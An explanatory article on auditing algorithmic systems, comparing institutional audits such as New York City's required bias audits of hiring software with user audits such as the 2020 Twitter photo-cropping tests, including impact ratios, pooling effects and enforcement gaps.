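# Institutional audits and user audits of algorithmic systems

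## What an algorithm audit is, who carries it out and what they can see

An algorithm audit is a systematic examination of an automated system. The auditor gathers evidence of how the system behaves and judges it against a standard, which may be a law, an industry norm, a promise the company has made or a view of what is fair. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) defines auditing as evaluation against "a set of predetermined criteria". Audits cover systems that rank job applicants, set credit limits, recommend videos and answer questions. Organisations use them to test compliance with a regulation, certify a product, check a developer's claims, monitor their own practices or find vulnerabilities.

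Unlike routine testing, an audit uses an outside standard. A bank's engineers do routine testing when they check that this month's credit-scoring software runs without errors and predicts repayment as well as last month's. To audit the software, they would collect evidence that can establish whether it meets a requirement somebody could hold the bank to, such as equal treatment of men and women.

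A single complaint appeals to a standard, as an audit does, but it rests on one instance. *User-Based Algorithmic Auditing* (Hacohen, 2023) recounts how the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney searched the web for her own name and got advertisements for arrest records. That result was grounds for a complaint, but it could have been chance. Sweeney then carried out an audit by comparing many names, and found that such advertisements appeared more often with names associated with Black people than with names associated with white people.

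*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) reserves the term "audit" for examinations in which the auditor has formal access to the system and reaches a definite outcome, such as pass or fail, on which others can act. Bandy (2021), in *Problematic Machine Behavior*, accepts any empirical study that investigates a public algorithmic system for potentially problematic behaviour, and found 62 of them. Bandy excluded nine papers that studied how people perceive an algorithm without testing the algorithm itself. The stricter definition is useful because a company can act on a verdict more easily than on a list of worrying patterns. But it would exclude most of what users do, regardless of their results, so a comparison of institutional and user audits needs the broader one. Even an official audit can miss inaccuracy, the treatment of disabled people or the experience of applicants,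 as *Data Patching* (2026) points out.

### Who carries out an audit

An institutional audit is one that an organisation with a formal role orders, commissions or runs. The organisation may be the developer, an auditor the developer has hired, or a regulator. In a user audit, people who use a system or are affected by it carry out the audit themselves, alone or together, with or without help from researchers.

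Audits are usually classified by the auditor's relation to the company. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock et al., 2022) distinguishes first-party audits by a company's own staff, second-party audits by paid contractors, and third-party audits by people who have no contract with the company. First-party auditors have the most access and the best chance of getting a fault fixed, but companies seldom publish what they find. Amazon is a partial exception, having made headlines in 2018 for abandoning a hiring algorithm after an internal review found that it discriminated against women. HireVue, which sells software for screening job candidates, commissioned a second-party audit from the consultancy ORCAA, then drew criticism for misrepresenting the results and putting the report behind a non-disclosure agreement. Third-party audits have been particularly influential in making harms public.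 In the best-known one, journalists at the news organisation ProPublica showed that a risk score used in American criminal justice falsely flagged Black defendants as likely reoffenders more often than white defendants.

Audits required by law fall into more than one of these categories. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires companies to assess the risks of their own data processing, which is first-party work. The EU's Digital Services Act requires a yearly independent audit of very large online platforms, but the platform hires the auditor, which makes this a second-party audit. Researchers also apply the labels differently. New York City requires an independent bias audit of hiring software, which Costanza-Chock and colleagues call a third-party audit, while Cen and Alur class the auditor as "external", their term for someone the audited organisation hires. A legal duty does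 not ensure that an audit is thorough. Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Checkbox*, studied compliance with the Digital Services Act and found inconsistent methods and little technical depth in the evaluation of AI systems.

A regulator can also carry out the audit itself. Under the UK's Online Safety Act, the communications regulator Ofcom may order a report from a "skilled person" or appoint people to carry out its own inspections and audits (Terzis, Veale and colleagues, 2024, *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*).

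User audits vary more. Some begin when a person notices an odd result and strangers try it for themselves, which researchers call everyday algorithm auditing. Others are carried out by groups. *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) describes BiddingForTravel, a website where customers of the travel agency Priceline reported their bids for hotel rooms and whether they had succeeded. The pooled reports led members to suspect that the "average bid" Priceline displayed as advice was false. Researchers sometimes build tools that let users test a system more thoroughly than they could by hand. In data donation, people share their own records from a system so that somebody can pool and analyse them. The communication researcher Anat Ben-David, for example, gathered screenshots of political advertisements from anonymous Facebook users in Israel and converted them into a searchable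 archive.

In *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits*, Li, Kingsley and colleagues (2023) treat user-driven audits as a new kind of third-party audit because the users have no contract with the company. They add that whether auditors are experts or users is separate from whether they have a contract. Employees trying out their own firm's product could carry out a user-driven first-party audit, and crowd workers paid by the firm could carry out a second-party one. In practice, user-driven audits differ more sharply from other audits in how loosely they are organized. Participants follow no common protocol, and many have no explicit goal or do not share one.

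An audit in which researchers recruit users therefore falls between an institutional audit and a user audit. The users contribute their real accounts and results. The researchers choose the question, sample and standard and analyze the data, much as a professional auditor would. But a university has no formal role in the company's affairs and usually no right to an answer from it. Hacohen calls such audits "user-assisted" and reserves "user-driven" for audits that users start and govern themselves.

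### Levels of access

Access means what an auditor can see or do. Suppose a bank uses software to score loan applications from 0 to 1,000 based on income, debts, years in the current job and postcode. The bank lends to anyone who scores at least 600. A woman applies and the bank refuses her.

A loan applicant who has only her own result knows what the bank decided, and she can check whether the data it used are correct if the bank shows them to her. But she can't tell whether someone with the same finances and a different address would have got the loan.

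Repeated queries can answer that. If the bank offers an online form that returns a score immediately, she can submit the same application many times, changing one entry each time. If the score falls from 610 to 570 when only the postcode changes, the postcode caused the drop. This is a black-box test, which uses only a system's inputs and outputs. Cen and Alur value such evidence because it undoubtedly comes from the system, and because the tester can try cases that have not yet arisen. But the applications are invented, so they do not show how many real people lose loans because of their address.

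When users pool their results, the audit draws on decisions about real people. Suppose 20 women and 20 men share the bank's decisions on their applications, and it approved 8 of the women (40 per cent) and 12 of the men (60 per cent). If the bank approves half of all women and half of all men who apply, a gap at least this wide would still appear by chance in about a quarter of such samples. With 200 people in each group, the same percentages would arise by chance less than once in ten thousand samples. But a larger sample does not correct for who chooses to join. People the bank has refused have more reason to join, and if refused women join more readily than refused men, the sample will show a gap even if the bank approves both groups at the same rate.

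Full decision records, meaning every application, score and outcome over some period, remove that problem. An auditor who has them can calculate approval rates for all applicants, compare women and men with similar finances, and check whether the scores predicted repayment equally well for both. The records do not show where a difference came from.

For that, the auditor needs the code and the training data, which here means the past loans from which the software learned. With these, the auditor can check whether postcode enters the calculation and whether loan officers in earlier years refused women more often. Reading the code may not be conclusive. Sandvig and colleagues remark that no company's program will contain a line that openly tests for race, and that harmful behaviour may come from the combination of an algorithm with particular data. When the discussion site Reddit published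 part of its ranking code, expert programmers disagreed in public about what it did. Auditors may also need to speak to the people who produced the documents and code. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which concerns the companies that build the most advanced models, recommends that auditors be able to interview staff, under legal safeguards against leaks.

An auditor with a higher level of access does not automatically see everything visible at the levels below. An auditor who has the code but no records cannot calculate the approval rate for women, and a team inside the bank may never learn what a refusal looked like to the person who received it. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) concludes that no single actor sees all of a complex system's behaviour and risks.

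Researchers disagree about how much access an audit needs. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors need more and distinguishes three further kinds. Grey-box access gives a limited view of a system's inner workings. White-box access extends to the model's internal parameters and the ability to retrain it. "Outside-the-box" access covers such things as source code, documentation, training data and the developer's own test results. Cen and Alur regard black-box access as the minimum and think full access is often unnecessary. They concede, though, that queries cannot reveal what developers intended or whether they followed good practice, which narrows the disagreement.

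Cen and Alur would settle the amount case by case, by treating the audit as a statistical hypothesis test. In the bank's case, the starting presumption might be that the software treats people with equal finances the same at every address. Anyone who doubts this has the burden of proof. The auditor decides beforehand how high a risk of a false alarm to tolerate, and can then calculate the evidence required. A legislature could equally choose the opposite presumption, in which case the bank would have to produce the evidence.

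### From paired testers to algorithm audits

The audit method predates the algorithmic systems it is now used to study. In the 1970s, economists in the research unit of the US Department of Housing and Urban Development developed audit studies to detect racial discrimination in housing. In the in-person version, matched testers who differ in race or sex approach the same landlord or employer, and the researchers compare how each is treated. Two people always differ in more than one respect, so other researchers sent letters instead. They prepared equivalent résumés, put "Emily" on some and "Lakisha" on others at random, and counted the replies. These studies measured how common discrimination was among many landlords or employers, without focusing on any one of them. An algorithm audit usually targets a single company, and Sandvig and colleagues expected that company to resist.

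They proposed five designs.

| Design | What the researcher does | Main difficulties |
|---|---|---|
| Code audit | Obtains and examines the algorithm | Trade secrecy; behaviour depends on data as well as code |
| Noninvasive user audit | Asks users what they saw, or collects records of their normal use | Faulty memory; unrepresentative samples; causes hard to establish |
| Scraping audit | Sends the system repeated automated requests | Legal risk; no random assignment |
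| Sock puppet audit | Runs programs that pose as users with chosen traits | Legal risk; puts false data into the system |
| Crowdsourced or collaborative audit | Pays people, or finds volunteers, to act as testers | Cost; false data if testers pretend to be someone else |

Sandvig and colleagues thought the crowdsourced design was the most promising, partly for a legal reason they found absurd. Researchers seemed likely to break the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act if they used a program to imitate a user, but not if they paid people to carry out the same tasks. That risk has eased somewhat since March 2020, when a US court ruled, in a case Sandvig had started, that creating fictitious accounts on employment sites is not a crime.

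Regulators, as well as outsiders, can use these designs. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Technical methods for regulatory inspection of algorithmic systems* (2021) recommends a nearly identical list to them. Data donation grew out of the noninvasive user audit, but it uses browser extensions and saved pages instead of relying on users' memory.

### The legal argument for user audits

Hacohen, a legal scholar, argues that a platform has the data, code and expertise to audit itself but may have a commercial interest in not finding harm. Independent auditors have the motive to look for harm but lack the access. Laws that require platforms to share data with researchers only partly solve this problem, because the platform still selects and supplies the evidence. Users have their own evidence because they know what they gave the system and what they got back. If enough of them pool it, they can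 reconstruct part of the company's records and check its official account, for instance by comparing its stated policy on removing posts with the removals users experienced.

User audits face practical and legal obstacles. One person's data are of little use until many others contribute theirs, most users cannot do the statistical analysis, and a company's terms of service may forbid automated data collection. Meta blocked several projects that had gathered Facebook and Instagram data through volunteers' browsers, alleging that they had breached its terms. Hacohen therefore proposes public funding, forums where users and experts could coordinate, rewards like those for whistleblowers, and a "safe harbour" that would shield researchers from liability.

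The published version of *User-based algorithmic auditing* (Hacohen, 2025) describes user audits as impartial, but "independent" would be a safer word. Volunteers have no obligation to the company, but they select themselves and may have a stake in the result. The article's argument is also strongest for systems whose output people see all day, such as those that choose advertisements or recommend videos, whereas a loan applicant sees only one decision.

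### Explanations, and three questions for every case

That applicant may also receive an explanation, which is information about how or why the system produced its output. The bank might write that her debts are too high for her income, or give a counterfactual explanation, which states the smallest change in the input that would have changed the decision. Explanation is separate from audit. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) point out in *Can AI be Auditable?* that outsiders can evaluate a system against a standard even when it is not explainable, although explanations help. An explanation can help the applicant decide which entry to vary in a query or which record to dispute. But because it comes from the bank, she needs some other form of access to check it.

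Cases as different as a city's hiring law and a thread of complaints on social media can be compared by asking three questions: who could see what, what did they find, and what changed afterwards? The third question reflects the purpose of auditing, which is accountability. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, defines accountability as a forum's power to demand information, discuss it and impose a sanction, and argues that there is no accountability without the sanction. The third question is also the hardest to answer, since a company that changes its system after an audit may have had other reasons to do so.

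## New York City's required bias audits of hiring software

In 2021, New York City passed Local Law 144, the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. The city began enforcing it on July 5, 2023. An employer that uses certain software to screen candidates must have an independent auditor calculate how people of each sex and race fare, and must publish the figures. This is an institutional audit because a legislature orders it, an employer commissions it and a professional carries it out.

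### What the law requires

The law covers software that uses machine learning, statistical modelling or similar techniques to give candidates a score, rank, label or recommendation. It applies only where that output substantially assists or replaces human discretion. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) narrowed this to cases where the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion drawn from other factors. An employer that gives the software's score the same weight as an interview is therefore not covered, even if the law covers a competitor that uses the same software.

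The law covers screening at any stage, so it still applies when a manager makes the final choice. It does not cover searching a bank of stored résumés or inviting people to apply. According to the department's guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), this is because those people have not yet applied for a specific position.

The employer, or the employment agency that uses the tool, is responsible for the audit. Most employers lease their software from a vendor, which has no duty under the law but may arrange an audit that its customers can rely on. The auditor must not have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, and must not work for the employer or vendor or have a financial interest in either. But the city keeps no list of approved auditors, and whoever commissions the audit chooses and hires the auditor, as platforms do under the EU's Digital Services Act.

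The auditor normally works from data on past use of the tool, meaning how many people in each category it assessed and how many it selected or scored highly. These data may come from several employers, which need not have been hiring for the same kind of job. An employer may rely on such a pooled audit if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool. If past data are too scarce, the auditor may use test data. The city has set no standard for test data, but the published summary must explain where they came from. The auditor may not infer anyone's sex or race. The rule does not entitle the auditor to see the code or the training data, or to learn whether high scorers turn out to be good at the job.

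Before using the tool, the employer must post a summary of the audit on the employment section of its website. The summary gives the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of people in each category, their selection or scoring rates, the impact ratios, and the number of people whose sex or race is unknown. An audit is valid for one year.

Employers must notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using such a tool, and must say which qualifications or characteristics it will assess. A general notice on the careers page is enough. The notice must also explain how to request an alternative selection process or an accommodation, if one is available. The law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) overstates this by calling it a right to "opt out", since the rule does not require employers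 to offer an alternative. These documents do not give applicants their own scores or the reason for a rejection.

### The impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

For a tool that selects or rejects applicants, the auditor first calculates each group's selection rate, which is the number of people selected divided by the number who applied. The impact ratio is that rate divided by the highest rate of any group. In the department's example, a tool selects 667 of 1,390 men (48.0 per cent) and 555 of 1,181 women (47.0 per cent), so the ratio for women is 0.98. The auditor repeats the calculation for each racial and ethnic category and for each combination of sex with race or ethnicity.

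A tool that scores candidates has no selection rate, because the employer sets the cutoff. The auditor instead calculates the share of each group that scored above the median for the whole sample. This share is called the scoring rate in the rule. A group's impact ratio is its scoring rate divided by the highest scoring rate of any group.

Men and women can have similar scoring rates but very different chances of getting an interview. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1.00. If the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers, and 16 of them are men, then 16 per cent of men and 4 per cent of women get an interview, for a ratio of 0.25 that the required audit would not show.

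The usual benchmark is a ratio of 0.8 between a group's selection rate and the highest group's. Under federal guidelines that predate hiring algorithms, enforcement agencies generally treat a lower ratio as evidence of adverse impact, which means that a practice disadvantages one group, whether or not anyone intended it. An employer that selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women has a ratio of exactly 0.8 and meets the benchmark. Agencies use this four-fifths rule as a rule of thumb for deciding what to investigate, and a low ratio does not by itself prove unlawful discrimination.

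Local Law 144 does not adopt this threshold or any other. Under the law, an employer whose audit shows an impact ratio of 0.3 may publish it and keep using the tool. The department's guidance only reminds employers that other laws prohibit discrimination. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026) warns that the Trump administration is attacking one of them, the federal protection against adverse impact. Burrows used to chair the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces this protection. An impact ratio cannot show whether a screening device measures what the job requires, which Burrows says is federal law's basic question about any such device.

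The department's example also shows how much a ratio can depend on a few people. Of its 14 combinations of sex and race or ethnicity, only one has a ratio below 0.8. The tool selected 7 of 17 Native American women, a rate 0.79 times that of white men. If it had selected one more, the ratio would have been 0.90. The auditor could also leave this ratio out, because the rule permits that for any category that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data, but the summary would still have to justify the omission and give the group's size and selection rate.

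Missing data matter more, because the example leaves out 250 people of unknown sex or race. The tool selected 170 of the 390 applicants known to be Black and 412 of the 797 known to be white, so the ratio of the Black selection rate to the white rate was 0.84. If 22 of the 250 were Black applicants whom the tool rejected, and the white rate stayed the same, the ratio would fall below 0.8.

### How pooling can hide unequal treatment

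An audit may combine different jobs, which can hide disparities in each of them. Suppose a tool screens applicants for two jobs, and each job has 100 applicants from group A and 100 from group B.

| | Selected from A | Selected from B | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.60 against B |
| Job 2 | 30 of 100 | 45 of 100 | 0.67 against A |
| Both jobs pooled | 80 of 200 | 75 of 200 | 0.94 against B |

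Both jobs fail the four-fifths test, but the pooled figure passes because the two disparities offset each other. The pooled figure therefore hides the disparity faced by someone from group B who applied only for job 1. Chance is an unlikely explanation for either job's gap. The standard test divides the gap between two selection rates by the amount that such gaps typically vary by chance, and treats a result of 1.96 or more as statistically significant. The result is 2.9 for job 1 and 2.2 for job 2, but only 0.5 for the pooled data, so an auditor who saw only the pooled data would conclude that no gap needed explaining.

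Pooling results across jobs can also create a disparity that doesn't exist within any one job. Suppose a tool selects half of the applicants from each group for one job and a tenth from each group for another. If 80 of 100 people from group A apply for the first job and the rest for the second, while group B does the reverse, the tool selects 42 people from A and 18 from B. The pooled ratio is 0.43, though the tool selected both groups at the same rate for each job. A pooled ratio, whether good or bad, therefore doesn't show how a tool treats applicants for a particular job.

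Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, showed that the first of these problems occurs in practice. They obtained records from pymetrics, a vendor that has job applicants play online games designed to measure traits such as willingness to take risks and processing speed. For each job, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 current employees from that of random people in its database. The model then classified each applicant as recommended or not recommended. The data covered about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022.

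Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3 per cent of white applicants and 52.5 per cent of Black applicants. The ratio is 0.90, and the company's own researchers had earlier found nothing in pooled results that would prompt scrutiny. Bommasani and colleagues then tested positions separately, as US guidelines require, wherever enough applicants had reported their race. They counted a position as showing adverse impact only if the ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant. Of 772 positions tested for Black applicants, 136 met both conditions. With hundreds of tests, some positions would do so by chance, so the researchers applied a stricter standard that corrects for this, which left 10.6 per cent of positions. These positions drew a disproportionate share of applicants, receiving 25.9 per cent of all applications from Black applicants.

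The study found these disparities even though pymetrics aimed to remove bias from every model. Outside researchers funded by the company had inspected seven of the models and confirmed that the training process included a constraint for this purpose. Checking how a company builds its models evidently can't replace checking their results for real applicants. The study is limited because only about 40 per cent of applicants reported their race, and because it counted "not recommended" as a rejection, although employers made the final decisions. The records also predate enforcement of Local Law 144 and come from several countries, so they don't show how common such disparities are in New York.

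Among people who applied for ten positions through pymetrics, the models rejected 4 per cent from all ten, more than would be expected by chance. Some employers shared a model, so one unfavourable assessment counted several times. To get the risk of rejection everywhere below one in a thousand, applicants would need to submit 25 applications, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent. Auditors cannot detect this pattern by comparing groups or by examining one employer at a time.

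### What researchers found when they looked for the audits

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) tested whether job applicants could find the public audits. Five months after enforcement began, 155 students acting as job seekers searched the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5 per cent) and notices to applicants from 13 (3 per cent).

These figures do not show that the other employers broke the law. An employer might not use such software, or might have decided that its software falls outside the legal definition. It might have sent the notice by email or put the report on an obscure page. It might have done an audit and withheld the results because it disliked them. Outsiders cannot tell these cases apart, so they cannot establish whether such an employer is complying. Wright and colleagues coined the term "null compliance" for this situation.

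Ben Fichter, whose firm had audited tools for a few dozen vendors, told the *Wall Street Journal* that many employers argued they were exempt because their tool did not entirely replace human decisions (cited in *New York City’s Law for Disclosure of AI in Hiring Falls Short*, 2024, from the state's society of accountants, NYSSCPA). A tool does not have to replace human decisions entirely to fall under the rule, but the rule leaves the employer to judge how much weight the tool's output carries.

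Wright and colleagues also point out that publishing an audit can be riskier than withholding it. Penalties run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, or at most $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation. A discrimination lawsuit can cost far more, and a published impact ratio of 0.6 could help someone bring one. The good results in the published audits are therefore hard to interpret. The students' search produced 13 distinct reports, in which 96 per cent of 386 impact ratios exceeded 0.8. Hiring software may be mostly fair by that measure, or employers with bad results may not be publishing them.

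Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, tried to collect every published audit. They searched for 18 months and found 44 reports covering 116 audits. They found audits for only about 2 per cent of Fortune 500 companies, though nearly all of these companies use software to track applicants. The city keeps no central collection, so the researchers spent hundreds of hours searching careers pages, privacy policies and auditors' websites. Employers often posted a new audit at the same web address as the old one, which erased the earlier figures. One report disappeared before the researchers had saved a proper copy.

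The audit reports had serious gaps. Many applicants' sex or race was missing, and Gerchick and colleagues calculated that tools could often violate the four-fifths rule once those applicants were taken into account. Some audits combined data in ways that readers could not separate, and some made questionable use of test data. The researchers also objected that the required measures do not reflect how employers use the tools. Much of this follows from what the city's rule permits, and none of it means that the auditors broke that rule. Even a perfect audit of this kind could not prove that software is unbiased, although early news stories described the law as requiring companies to do so.

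### A broader audit in Barcelona

An audit of a public employment agency in Barcelona shows what examining the whole hiring process can add. The agency, Barcelona Activa, belongs to the city council and matches registered job seekers with employers. An analyst turns an employer's requirements into filters and keywords, searches for candidates on a commercial platform called TalentClue, reviews the resulting profiles and sends the employer a shortlist. Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, divided this process into seven stages and analyzed about 497,000 records, each pairing a candidate with a vacancy, from September 2017 to September 2022.

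Overall, men and women had statistically indistinguishable outcomes. But in shortlists for mid-salary jobs, the impact ratio for women was 0.79, and Galdón-Clavell found a ratio of 0.77 for women aged 46 to 55. Both are just below the benchmark. The ratio for non-binary candidates was far lower, at 0.30, but it is based on only 285 people. The records also lack candidates' qualifications and experience, so some of the differences may reflect how well candidates suited the jobs.

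The most striking result was that nobody aged 55 or over appeared in the records, although this group made up 15.6 per cent of the city's labour force. Galdón-Clavell found this by comparing the candidates with official labour statistics. An impact ratio could not have revealed it, because a group with no candidates has no selection rate. New York's audits would also have missed it because they cover only sex, race and ethnicity. They might not have covered the Barcelona system at all, since New York's guidance exempts uses such as searching a database for people who have not applied for a specific vacancy.

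Even this audit could not determine what caused the disparities. The vendor did not tell the agency or the audit team how TalentClue matched and ranked people. The agency kept no record of which profiles a search left out, how analysts chose their keywords or why they preferred one candidate to another, so a right to inspect its records could not provide this information. The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates narrowed from 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, but without such records nobody can say whether the software, the analysts or the applicants had changed.

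### Enforcement

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, reported that the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 was "ineffective". *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, gives the fullest account of how the auditors worked. They wrote it for a consultancy that sells bias audits and so gains from stricter enforcement.

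The Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 line and posed as people with complaints about hiring software. Three-quarters of the calls never reached the department, according to DLA Piper. An operator told one caller to take the complaint to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. The department received very few real complaints and had not tried to find out why. Because most of the test calls never got through, the low number of complaints does not establish that applicants had little to complain about.

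The Comptroller's staff also repeated the department's review of 32 companies with published audits. They identified at least 17 potential violations where the department had found one problem. The potential violations involved the quality of audits, the independence of auditors, the data and the way companies had posted results, and nobody had fully investigated them. Because the review covered only companies that had published audits, the results don't show whether most employers, which had published nothing, were complying.

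According to Timko and Schmidt, the department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's thirteen recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to handle complaints better, check whether employers renew their audits each year, and make more use of interviews and software demonstrations. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had identified. These refusals weaken the reply considerably, because an agency that waits for complaints will seldom discover an employer that never tells applicants about its software. Wright and colleagues had believed the law gave the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller's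 staff concluded that the department had this power and rarely used it.

The department now has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's alert to clients from November, describes a larger budget, more staff and a new division for research and data analysis, and advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use. In October, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported that Levine's strategy for AI emphasized enforcing existing laws. The law's requirements have not changed; in summer 2026 the city's official rules page, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*, still showed the rule that took effect in July 2023. New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires a study of how algorithmic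 tools affect employees. More staff could help the department check published audits properly. But to deal with employers that publish nothing, it would have to ask them what software they use and how much weight they give it.

### What applicants can find out

An applicant in New York can read the notice and the audit summary, if they exist, and she knows whether she got an interview. She cannot tell from this how the tool treated her, because she does not know her own score and the summary may pool her prospective employer's data with data from companies hiring for quite different jobs.

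An applicant also cannot easily run a black-box test. Each job application takes effort, and any response may reflect a recruiter's judgment as well as the software's output. With pymetrics, a second application might not even have been a new test, because the company stored each applicant's game results and reused them for any position the person applied for within 330 days. Two employers could therefore reject an applicant based on the same game results, and sometimes the same model, without the applicant knowing.

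A user audit would require many applicants to pool their outcomes, along with their sex, race and the job they applied for. They would first have to find out that employers had used the same software to assess them. The department asks people who complain to give the name and type of the tool, but an employer that ignores the notice requirement conceals that information.

Two job seekers are trying to get more information through an older law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970. In January 2026 Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik sued Eightfold, which supplies hiring software to large employers, on behalf of themselves and other applicants. In their complaint, *Kistler et al. v. Eightfold AI Inc* (2026), they allege that Eightfold gathers data from public sources, including details that applicants never supplied, and scores each person from 0 to 5 on "likelihood of success". They say employers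 often discard low scorers before a person has looked at the application. The plaintiffs argue that these assessments are consumer reports under the Act. If so, applicants would have rights they already have over a background check, including the right to see the report and dispute errors in it.

In April, Eightfold asked the court to dismiss the case. According to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026), the company argues that it makes software employers use internally to analyze information applicants have provided, and that it is not a consumer reporting agency. The two sides therefore disagree about the facts as well as the law. Eightfold's description is more convincing if its software only processes what the applicant and employer supply than if it brings in outside data, which would make the company look more like one that compiles background reports. In October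 2026, Mills's *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (2026) still listed the suit among those testing the reach of existing law.

If the plaintiffs won, applicants could see their own reports, a kind of evidence that Local Law 144 does not give them. An applicant could discover that her report lists a job she never held or that she received a score of 1, but she still would not know whether women receive lower scores than equally qualified men. If many applicants shared their reports, they could compare scores for the same job and begin to answer that question without the vendor's help. Because these applicants would be self-selected, their results would need checking against fuller records.

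### The value of a public record

The best argument for New York's law is that it made employers publish figures that outsiders had rarely been able to see, and even the law's critics rely on those figures. Wright and colleagues acknowledge that the law increased public information about some hiring tools. Gerchick and colleagues turned the scattered reports into an open dataset, which lets researchers compare tools, auditors and years. The department and then the Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies from lists compiled by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union, where Gerchick works. Reviewers found the 17 potential violations because they had published audits to check. They could not have done this with private audits, such as those that firms carry out on their own systems.

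This defence is sound for employers that publish their audits, but much weaker for the market as a whole, because employers largely decide whether the law covers them and have reason to withhold poor results. A pooled ratio of 0.94 can also do harm if applicants or judges take it as proof that a tool is fair for every job.

Several of the faults would be easy to fix. Gerchick and colleagues recommend creating a central repository, standardizing the format and preserving old reports. The pymetrics results suggest that reports should also give the counts for each job wherever enough people have applied. Auditors working from past applications could do this with the data they already use, provided employers kept a record of which job each person had applied for.

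## Twitter's photo cropping: tests by users, then by the company

Anyone could test the photo-cropping software on Twitter (now X) by posting a picture and looking at the preview. Job applicants in New York cannot easily test the software that screens them in this way. In September 2020, many Twitter users posted pictures to find out whether the previews favoured white faces. The company then audited the same software itself, so the results of the user audit and the institutional audit can be compared directly.

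### How the software chose a crop

Twitter introduced the cropping software in January 2018 to make photos a consistent size and fit more posts on a screen. When a photo did not fit the preview, the software chose which part to show using a model that predicts saliency, meaning how strongly each part of an image attracts people's gaze. Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra (2021) explain in *Image Cropping on Twitter* that the company trained this model on three public datasets of human eye movements. The model scored each point on a grid laid over the image, and the software usually cropped the photo around the highest-scoring point. The model gave high scores to people, but also to objects, text and high-contrast backgrounds. If a photo showed two people far apart, the preview could leave one out, even if their scores were nearly equal.

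Twitter had tested the model for bias before releasing it. Staff combined two faces in one image, in random order, and recorded which face contained the highest-scoring point. They compared white faces with Black, Indian and Asian faces, and men with women, using 200 trials for each comparison. A Twitter engineer quoted in BBC News' *Twitter investigates racial bias in image previews* said the tests took place in 2017 and found "no significant bias". Outsiders could not check this because the company had not published the tests. Twitter's *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* (2020) called that omission an oversight.

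### The tests users made

On September 18, 2020, Colin Madland, a white PhD student, posted on Twitter about a fault in the video-call service Zoom that kept removing a Black colleague's head from the picture. He noticed that Twitter's preview of the screenshot showed only Madland. He swapped the two sides of the image, and the preview still left out his colleague.

The next day an engineer, Tony Arcieri, posted what became the best-known test. He put a portrait of Mitch McConnell, a white US senator, at one end of a very tall image and one of Barack Obama at the other, with so much white space between them that no preview could show both. The preview showed McConnell whichever man was on top.

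Other users proposed explanations and tested them, and PetaPixel's *Twitter’s Photo Cropping Algorithm Draws Heat for Possible Racial Bias* (2020) includes several of these tests. Changing the colour of the ties made no difference, but inverting the colours of the whole image reversed the result, as did using a photo of Obama with a brighter smile. MyJoyOnline reported that one user had reversed it by giving Obama glasses and removing McConnell's. Twitter's chief design officer, Dantley Davis, found that editing out Madland's glasses and facial hair seemed to correct the crop.

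These were black-box tests, and some were well designed. Swapping the two portraits showed that the software was not simply selecting the top of an image. But McConnell's repeated appearance was evidence about only two photographs, and the reversals showed that a smile or glasses could decide the outcome. The tests therefore could not separate the effect of skin colour from those of contrast, background and other features of the pictures.

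Users' tests could not show how often the software favoured white people, because users chose which faces to test and which results to share. Suppose the software shows the white man in 52 per cent of random pairs of one white and one Black man. If a thousand people each test one pair, about 520 will get a preview of the white man and 480 a preview of the Black man. If only the first group posts its results, readers will see 520 examples of apparent bias and no counterexamples.

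One Twitter user counted the results of 92 trials with photos from a research collection of faces. Every face had a plain white background, and Yee and colleagues report that the software favoured Black faces. With so few trials, chance could move the result about ten percentage points in either direction. But the reversal also fits the idea that the model responds to contrast, since light skin stands out less against white.

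### Everyday algorithm auditing

*Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) uses the cropping case to explain how people investigate harmful behaviour in systems they use every day. The researchers collected 15 such cases and identified four phases. First, somebody notices a problem, usually by accident. Second, they tell others about it. Third, people propose explanations and test them, often building on each other's results. Fourth, they press for a remedy through publicity, legal action or demands on the company. An audit can move back and forth between these phases or end before reaching the last.

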